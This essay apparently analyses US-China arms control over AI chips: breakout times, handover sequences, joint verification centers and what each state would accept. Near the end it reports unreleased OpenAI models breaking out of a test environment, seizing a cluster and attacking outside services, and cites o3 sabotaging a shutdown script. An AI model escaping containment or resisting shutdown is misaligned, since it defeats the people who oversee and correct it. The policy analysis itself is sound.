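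The other dispute was over who would give up what first. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was working. Within days, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks (Smith, 1946, *501.BC Atomic/6–2246*, a diplomatic telegram). Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own program while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs without the controls it wanted.

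The American sequence also protected the United States if the plan failed halfway. The Acheson-Lilienthal report noted that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition, so a breakdown would leave the country "in a favorable position." A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand contains the complaint that Baruch's plan "postponed everything essential."

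The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan on December 31, 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. The United States would not give up its bombs without adequate controls, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, and Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

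### Who would hand over chips first

The United States would face a similar choice with AI chips. Suppose the United States and China agree that each may keep 1 million H100e under national control and must put the rest under joint control. Based on their stocks in early 2026, the United States would hand over 14.6 million H100e and China 800,000.

If the United States went first, it would need 289 days for the example's training run, while China would need 161. If China had 2.7 million H100e, the top of the earlier range, it would need 107 days. The United States would have given up its lead before learning how many chips China had. If China went first, it would need 289 days while the United States still needed 19, and China would have to trust the United States to follow.

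The two countries could also move in equal steps, each handing over 10 percent of its original stock at a time. The American breakout margin would turn positive only at the seventh step, when the United States would have 4.7 million H100e left under its own control and China would have 540,000. Equal steps would therefore protect the American lead for most of the transition, much as Baruch's sequence did.

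Lilienthal's group wanted the Authority to control raw materials first. The equivalent for chips would be to start by putting new production under joint control. The United States would keep its existing chips while inspectors learned how many China was making, and neither country could use the negotiations to build up its stock. Later American transfers could depend on specific steps in China, such as completing a count of its data centers.

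If the jointly controlled chips stayed in Virginia and Texas, the United States could take them back in a crisis, so it would have given up much less in practice than on paper. Chinese negotiators would have the same objection that the Soviet Union had to Hanford and Oak Ridge, the main American plants for making bomb material.

### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a limit, which would be lowered as algorithms improved. The suggested limit, 1e24 FLOP, is the same as in the later MIRI draft, but that draft would stop larger runs everywhere, while MAGIC would continue them at its facility.

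MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model at the time. It would move on to more capable models slowly, and only if it succeeded. This wouldn't take a large share of the world's chips at first. In about six days, a facility with 100,000 H100e could do as much computing as GPT-4's training required.

The facility would have no internet connection. Staff would undergo background checks, work in separate groups so that few people saw everything, and agree not to join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They acknowledge that a single center could slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches. As an alternative, they consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though more laboratories would be harder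 to secure.

The proposal explicitly leaves out whether countries would accept such a ban and what laws they would need to enforce it. It relies first on cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, and later on tracking chips. This might stop a company from breaking the rules, but a government planning a breakout could order its cloud companies to cooperate with it. Unless the chips also moved, the United States could still complete the example's run in 19 days. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a global cap on compute, which would keep the project from being drawn into a race. A cap on training runs alone would leave the same problem.

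A shared project could also help a country break out. The country's researchers might take home methods that let them train a dangerous model with less computing power. If they could copy a finished model, they wouldn't need to train one, and their country's breakout time could be a few days. So protecting the model could matter more than protecting the chips.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a different kind of shared project, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, grow gradually and absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than projects led by large technology companies or individual countries.

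For China, however, the early stages could make an American breakout more dangerous. The 19-day estimate assumes that the United States can pool chips that competing companies now hold, and this partnership would do much of that pooling in advance. It would put American and allied chips under joint control, but China wouldn't hold any of the keys until the last stage.

### A data center for checking records

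Harack and colleagues describe a more limited facility, a neutral data center that both rivals build, monitor and secure together. It would mainly check records of what each country's own data centers had done. The earlier idea of repeating some of an operator's declared work needs a data center like this, because neither side would send its secrets to a site its rival controlled.

Suppose China wants to show that a training run followed the rules. During the run, equipment in the Chinese data center produces "cryptographic commitments," short codes that tie China to particular data without revealing it. The United States receives the codes. China later sends the encrypted data to the neutral center, where computers confirm that it matches the codes and test whether the run was legal. American officials learn the result but never see the data.

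Both countries' keys could also lock a model when it left the data center that trained it. The United States would release its key only after the model passed the tests, so the developer, which might have spent heavily on the model, would have a strong reason to cooperate.

Making the center trustworthy would be difficult. Harack and colleagues suggest starting with a new building, because inspectors would have to check every inch of an old one. The two countries would examine the equipment together, since either could tamper with it if left alone. They can't check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so they would rely partly on simpler devices around the chips, which they could make together in older factories. They would then use cameras and sensors to monitor for tampering, and inspectors might have to attend repairs.

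The software would need similar checks. Engineers from both countries would review the programs, and the hardware would produce cryptographic proof that it was running the approved versions. Harack and colleagues also suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. American and Soviet teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, so there is some precedent.

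If the automatic tests gave an unclear answer, human reviewers could look at selected data inside the center. Because a person's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, a reviewer might report only yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that observers outside could see. In extreme cases, reviewers might have to live and work in isolation for years.

Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no public solution to the main security problems. Few if any institutions can withstand a sustained attack by the most capable governments. Nvidia's Hopper chips can hide data from a data center's operator, but Nvidia didn't design that protection to resist sophisticated physical attacks, which a host government would be especially well placed to carry out.

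### Secret use and open seizure

A center that only checked records would leave both countries' breakout times unchanged, because each country would keep control of its own chips. It would help by detecting violations, but it would have to do so quickly. If the United States sent its records once a month, it could finish a 19-day run before the first check. Locking finished models with both countries' keys would help in that case, provided the American government couldn't remove the lock.

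Putting most of the chips under joint control would do more. Neither country could quietly use them for a forbidden run without the other's approval, unless it could defeat the locks without setting off an alarm. The greater danger is that the host government expels its partner and takes the chips.

The table shows how long the run in the example would take if a host with 1 million H100e of its own seized a joint facility. The smallest facility could repeat 1 percent of the work done on the American and Chinese chip stocks of early 2026.

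| Chips in the joint facility (H100e) | Run if the locks fail at once (days) | Run if the locks hold for 90 days (days) | Run if the other side destroys the chips (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 246 | 260 | 289 |
| 1 million | 145 | 190 | 289 |
| 10 million | 26 | 108 | 289 |

Seizing a center that only checked records would gain the host little computing power, though it might expose the other side's secrets. Seizing 10 million chips could let the host complete a breakout in 26 days. The other side would notice the seizure immediately, so it would need only the usual 30 days to respond, which is still four days longer than the host would need.

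The locks are therefore essential at a large facility. Harack and colleagues think engineers could probably bypass simple locks on racks of chips, while locks built into the chips might be extremely hard to defeat. They also suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every data-storing device in the center. Wiping would protect half-trained models and secret records, but the host could still use the chips. The other side would have to destroy the chips to lengthen the host's breakout time.

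Splitting the facilities between the two rivals, as Lilienthal's group proposed for nuclear plants, would work poorly with today's chip stocks. If the United States and China pooled all 17.4 million H100e and put half in each country, either could seize its half and, if the chips had no working locks, complete a breakout in 33 days. China's breakout time would fall from 161 days, so the arrangement would be a form of leveling up. If they first cut the pool to 4 million, each country would host 2 million and need 145 days.

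Putting the data centers in third countries would make them harder for either rival to seize, but the host could then threaten to shut them down. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hosts to weaken that threat. They also suggest that rivals move chips into neutral data centers gradually and in step, so that each would have more to lose over time by leaving the agreement. As with proportional cuts, moving equal percentages would preserve the American lead in the chips still at home, so the United States would have to move a larger share than China to end up equal.

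## Which states would accept which option

Under nearly every way of equalizing breakout margins, the United States would give up more chips than China, whether it destroyed them, sent them abroad or put them under joint control. Friedman doubts that both governments could accept such terms. China would like a deal that gave its companies time to catch up and access to American algorithms, but those are the concessions the United States is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment enforced by inspectors.

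Two governments can agree only if some set of terms leaves both better off than having no deal. Such terms are hard to find for chips. The ratios proposed for export policy by Moolenaar and by Phillips-Robins and Tan, from 8:1 to 10:1, are far from parity, and China is unlikely to give up its chance of ever reaching parity. Better inspections would not help, because the two sides would disagree about the terms themselves.

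If the United States retired some of its own chips, it would lengthen only the American breakout time, which would give China more time to stop an American breakout. The time the United States has to stop a Chinese breakout depends on China's chips, and in the running example the United States had about 101 days to spare at the start of 2026. An American president would therefore need some other reason to agree to retire chips.

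### Why the leader might accept a tighter cap

One possible reason is that those 101 days won't last. If algorithms improved threefold in a year and Huawei added 880,000 H100e, China's breakout time would fall from 161 days to under 60 in about eight months. After that, the United States could no longer count on stopping a Chinese breakout in time. A treaty could prevent this by capping China's chip stock and restricting research on algorithms. China would be very unlikely to accept a low cap unless the United States accepted one too, so limiting China might require a deep American cut.

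This argument doesn't require China to overtake the United States in chips, which looks a long way off. If American companies kept buying most of Nvidia's output, they would add roughly 20 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei. Huawei's output would have to double every year for more than four years to match that. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite estimates that American and allied control over the main inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years, and conclude that Washington should use that time to stay ahead. A leader would have more reason to bargain if Chinese chip production grew faster than American purchases for several years in a row.

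**Inspection of the rival** is worth most to a government that knows little about it. Public estimates leave China's breakout time uncertain by about 100 days, and inspectors could narrow that range considerably. But the United States might learn some of the same things without a treaty. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies collect more information on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor computing without the other country's help. If they succeeded, Washington would have less reason to give up chips in exchange for inspections. The case for that exchange would be stronger if the agencies' private estimates of China's stock varied as much as the public ones do, and if China offered to open some of its sites.

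**The danger of losing control of AI** could persuade even a government that was sure of winning the race to accept one of these options. In July 2026, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't always lead people to support limits. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still got around the script in 7 of 100. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a sign that AI systems are starting to protect themselves. Yet they want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible, because they don't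 believe a treaty would restrain China. A government's decision to hold back its own companies at some economic cost would be better evidence that it took the danger seriously.

**Concessions on other matters** would have to be very large. If the United States leveled down to China's stock, it would give up chips that earn roughly $138 billion a year at CoreWeave's rate. By comparison, the tariff arrangement the two presidents reached in September 2026 covers $30 billion of goods, according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*.

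China's record of keeping promises is also mixed. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. China's shipments of rare earths, the minerals Washington most wants, are still far below their earlier level.

A more valuable trade might involve nuclear weapons. In September, Trump urged Xi to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia. China could in principle limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal in return for limits on American chips, so each country would limit something that worries the other. Such a trade is speculative, and it would make two difficult negotiations depend on each other.

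**Advantages that a chip cap doesn't affect** might also reassure the leader. Friedman credits the United States with stronger legal institutions, private technical expertise, capital markets and alliances. It is unclear whether these would keep American AI ahead if both countries had the same number of chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months. Chinese developers have stayed that close with about a ninth as many chips, so they might close the gap quickly if the numbers were equal.

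Chinese companies may also have had help from Western models. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of such models. If American companies could prevent this copying, their lead might last longer under a cap. Comparing Chinese and American models trained without it, and with the same amount of computation, would be a good test.

A cap could also shift the competition to industries where China is already ahead. The essay on AI 2040 lists batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and some kinds of drones, among others. The United States leads in AI chips but trails in many of the machines that AI might control, so it has good reason to be careful about giving up its chips.

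### When an enforced tie is better than a race

A simple calculation shows how confidence in winning can outweigh fear of AI. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1 and an enforced tie at 0.6. It values both losing the race and losing control of AI at 0. If a tie removes the risk of losing control, the government prefers it when:

0.6 > chance of winning × (1 − risk of losing control)

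The last column of the table adds a 25 percent chance that the rival cheats on the agreement and wins, which lowers the value of the tie from 0.6 to 0.45. All the values are illustrative.

| Government's estimate of its chance of winning | Risk of losing control above which it prefers a tie | The same, with a 25% chance that the rival cheats and wins |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any | Any |
| 50% | Any | 10% |
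| 80% | 25% | 44% |
| 95% | 37% | 53% |

Mutual overconfidence is as serious an obstacle to an agreement as mistrust. If both governments think they have an 80 percent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, but neither will sign until it believes the risk of losing control is above 25 percent.

The result also depends on how bad a government considers losing control of AI compared with losing to its rival. If it considers loss of control much worse, and values it at −1 instead of 0, the threshold in the 80 percent row falls from 25 percent to 11 percent.

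Verification can lower the chance that a rival cheats successfully, so it can move a government from the last column toward the middle one. It can't show who would win the race or how satisfied a government should be with a tie.

### China's reasons to agree or refuse

The AI 2040 plan assumes that China will want a deal because it would otherwise lose. In its scenario, the United States has a large lead in chips and AI capabilities by 2029, and the lead keeps growing. That would put China in the top row of the table, where a tie is better than a race at any level of risk.

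The essay gives several reasons to doubt this. China might narrow the eight-month gap. Even if the gap stayed the same, it might not be enough for the United States to dominate, and if it were, Chinese leaders might not realize it in time. China is a rising and confident power, so it would be surprising if a few years of AI progress persuaded its leaders that they needed one of the most invasive agreements in history.

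Chinese public commentary is consistent with this. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators claimed before the September talks that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American restrictions, but thought these would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. State media have reasons to sound confident, so this is weak evidence of what Xi believes. Beijing's refusal to let in large numbers of H200 chips is stronger evidence, because it leaves Chinese companies with less computing power now for the sake of independence later.

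Chinese leaders might also refuse even if they understand the danger. Friedman thinks they could prefer weaker AI under their own control to more capable AI under international supervision, because supervision would expose sensitive research, restrict military development and weaken the Communist Party's authority. He also doubts that the Chinese state could easily comply with a treaty, because he sees it as good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to the military.

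These concerns count most against plans that would keep inspectors in Chinese data centers for decades. China might find it easier to accept a build-down in which the United States made the deeper cuts, because inspectors would not have to monitor how the remaining chips were used.

In an online reply to the essay, the AI Futures Project conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But it said the United States would then be more likely to want a deal, since the party falling behind generally has more reason to want one.

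That is probably right, but both governments have to sign a treaty. If China pulled ahead, it might become the leader that is reluctant to sign. In the table's example, both governments would accept a perfectly enforced tie if each put its own chance of winning below 60 percent, even if neither feared AI. The best time to negotiate may therefore be when the race looks close and neither side is confident of winning.

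### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg argue the opposite of Friedman in an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization. They think China would be eager to sign because it is behind in advanced models and chips, and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. In their view, American authorities would enforce the treaty as domestic law, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese developers didn't obey it. They see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write rules that favor Beijing.

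The article also says that verification is almost impossible against a hostile government, because the same AI model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.

The argument is strong against rules on how countries use their chips, but much weaker against agreements to reduce the number of chips, because destroying chips shrinks the inventory. Verification might make a large secret breakout unlikely to succeed, but it could not prove that no hidden stock existed.

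In one of the article's historical examples, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War but lacked the will to enforce it, so better detection would not have helped.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, without seeking an agreement. But their own evidence shows how widely such controls can be evaded. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Denial therefore needs good monitoring, as a treaty would, but it gives the United States no right to inspect anything in China. The evasion isn't evidence that China would break a treaty, because China never agreed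 to the American rules.

Chinese officials have reasons for distrust too. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Friedman thinks even a well-monitored AI agreement would require both sides to trust the original chip counts, the monitoring equipment, the standards of evidence and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. Monitoring also gives neither government a reason to stay in the agreement after technology, leadership or the balance of power changes.

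### What the two governments have said

In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. The presidents met again in Washington on September 24. The Chinese foreign ministry's official account (2026), *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other." He also called for keeping AI under human control and preventing its misuse.

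*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements after the visit. The two governments agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that his administration shares MIRI's fear of machines far smarter than people.

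Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the United States wanted the two countries to avoid misunderstandings, warn each other quickly about serious incidents, and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help them agree on what counts as a forbidden capability, a definition that all the breakout calculations assume.

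Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and would not affect how many chips they have.

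At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful."

At the Shenzhen meeting, chips were more a source of friction than a subject for joint limits. The US rule on remote access had come out three days earlier, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. In a Fox News interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such sales would add to China's stock while keeping American chips ahead in quality,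 so they would be closer to slow leveling up than to a build-down.

The talks may continue at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the presidents are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted by HeadTopics, thinks Xi has been trying to drag things out and keep talking. But delay currently favors the United States in stocks of chips, where its lead could keep growing.

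None of these American or Chinese statements endorses reducing either country's chip stock. Both governments support talks about AI risks and say they want humans to stay in control, but neither position commits them to slowing AI development, let alone destroying chips.

### What companies and employees mean by pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories believe that companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. IFP says that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, and the former Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis have publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development.

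This is a significant change for an industry that earns its money from advancing AI. But the employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, and IFP notes that their request could cover many different policies. IFP's version would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If developers crossed one, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to safety research or serving customers. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

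This kind of pacing would not change breakout margins. If American companies moved half their chips from research to serving customers, the government could order them to move the chips back, and the training run in the example would still take 19 days.

Supporters of pacing may even oppose equal chip stocks. IFP wants Washington to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines, partly because a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated research. It also recommends using the dialogue with China to develop shared guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. On this view, slowing down feels safe for the United States because it is far ahead, and leveling down would remove that lead.

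Some Americans want to go further. On November 22, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay that warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. A pause on developing new models would not necessarily remove any chips. The ban on AI data centers that IFP mentions and opposes would come closer to a chip limit. A ban on new American data centers would cap only the American side, since China could keep building.

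### What each group of states might accept

Friedman reports that individual AI 2040 authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. He thinks a realistic process would begin with narrow obligations and concessions that each side could reverse. The two countries could notify each other of certain activities, allow limited visits to civilian data centers, test models for specific dangers, and relax some export controls in return for compliance. The visits could shorten detection times a little and give both sides practice at counting chips, but none of these steps would by itself make the American margin positive.

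An American president who wanted a deep cut would also need domestic political support. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls spending, courts would hear property disputes, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. That support would have to last beyond one presidency.

Friedman expects the countries that make or host chips to bargain for security guarantees, exemptions, access to technology and a share of the industry's profits. Some hosts already have to adapt to decisions made in Washington. The November rule requires licenses for certain chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but HeadTopics reports that it exempts companies with headquarters in the United States.

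In the table, "stated" means a government has announced the position or already follows it as policy. "Inferred" means the judgment is based on a country's interests or its broader statements. For example, Trump's opposition to international regulation is stated, but his likely response to a particular treaty is inferred. The chip-producing states are Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The host states include current hosts, such as Malaysia and the UAE, and possible hosts, such as Canada and Mongolia.

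| Option | United States | China | Chip-producing states | Host states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Accepts (stated) | Accepts (stated) | Would probably support it (inferred) | Would probably support it (inferred) |
| US limits on chip sales to China | Imposes them but allows some sales (stated) | Opposes them (stated) | The Netherlands restricts some machine sales (stated); others would comply reluctantly (inferred) | Would dislike losing Chinese customers (inferred) |
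| Same percentage cut for both | Unlikely, although it would keep its lead (inferred) | Unlikely, because it would stay far behind (inferred) | Would want compensation if production also stopped (inferred) | Would want their own data centers exempted (inferred) |
| Equal, low chip stocks | Very unlikely while it is far ahead (inferred) | Possible if inspections were limited (inferred) | Would want compensation for lost sales (inferred) | Would want their own data centers exempted (inferred) |
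| Halt to chip production | Unlikely (inferred) | Possible only if it expected to fall further behind (inferred) | Taiwan would resist most; all would want compensation (inferred) | Mixed: existing chips would gain value, but growth would stop (inferred) |
| MIRI draft: declared facilities and a near-freeze on AI | Very unlikely under Trump (inferred) | Unlikely: intrusive inspections and a lasting American lead in chips (inferred) | Possible, since monitored production could continue (inferred) | Possible if they had a say in the rules (inferred) |
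| AI 2040: inspected data centers and continued growth | Unlikely: it would share research and let China catch up (inferred) | Possible, but inspections would be a major obstacle (inferred) | Likely to welcome continued sales (inferred) | Possible in return for money and influence (inferred) |
| Chips hosted within the rival's reach | Very unlikely (inferred) | Very unlikely (inferred) | Little affected if production continued (inferred) | Canada doubtful; Mongolia possible for payment and a say (inferred) |
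| Small joint center for checking records | Possible as a pilot (inferred) | Possible as a pilot if it protected secrets (inferred) | Would probably support it (inferred) | Possible, with little to lose (inferred) |
| Most chips under joint control | Very unlikely: it would hand over far more (inferred) | Unlikely unless the United States moved first (inferred) | Would want to keep selling chips (inferred) | Possible for payment, but with a risk of seizure (inferred) |
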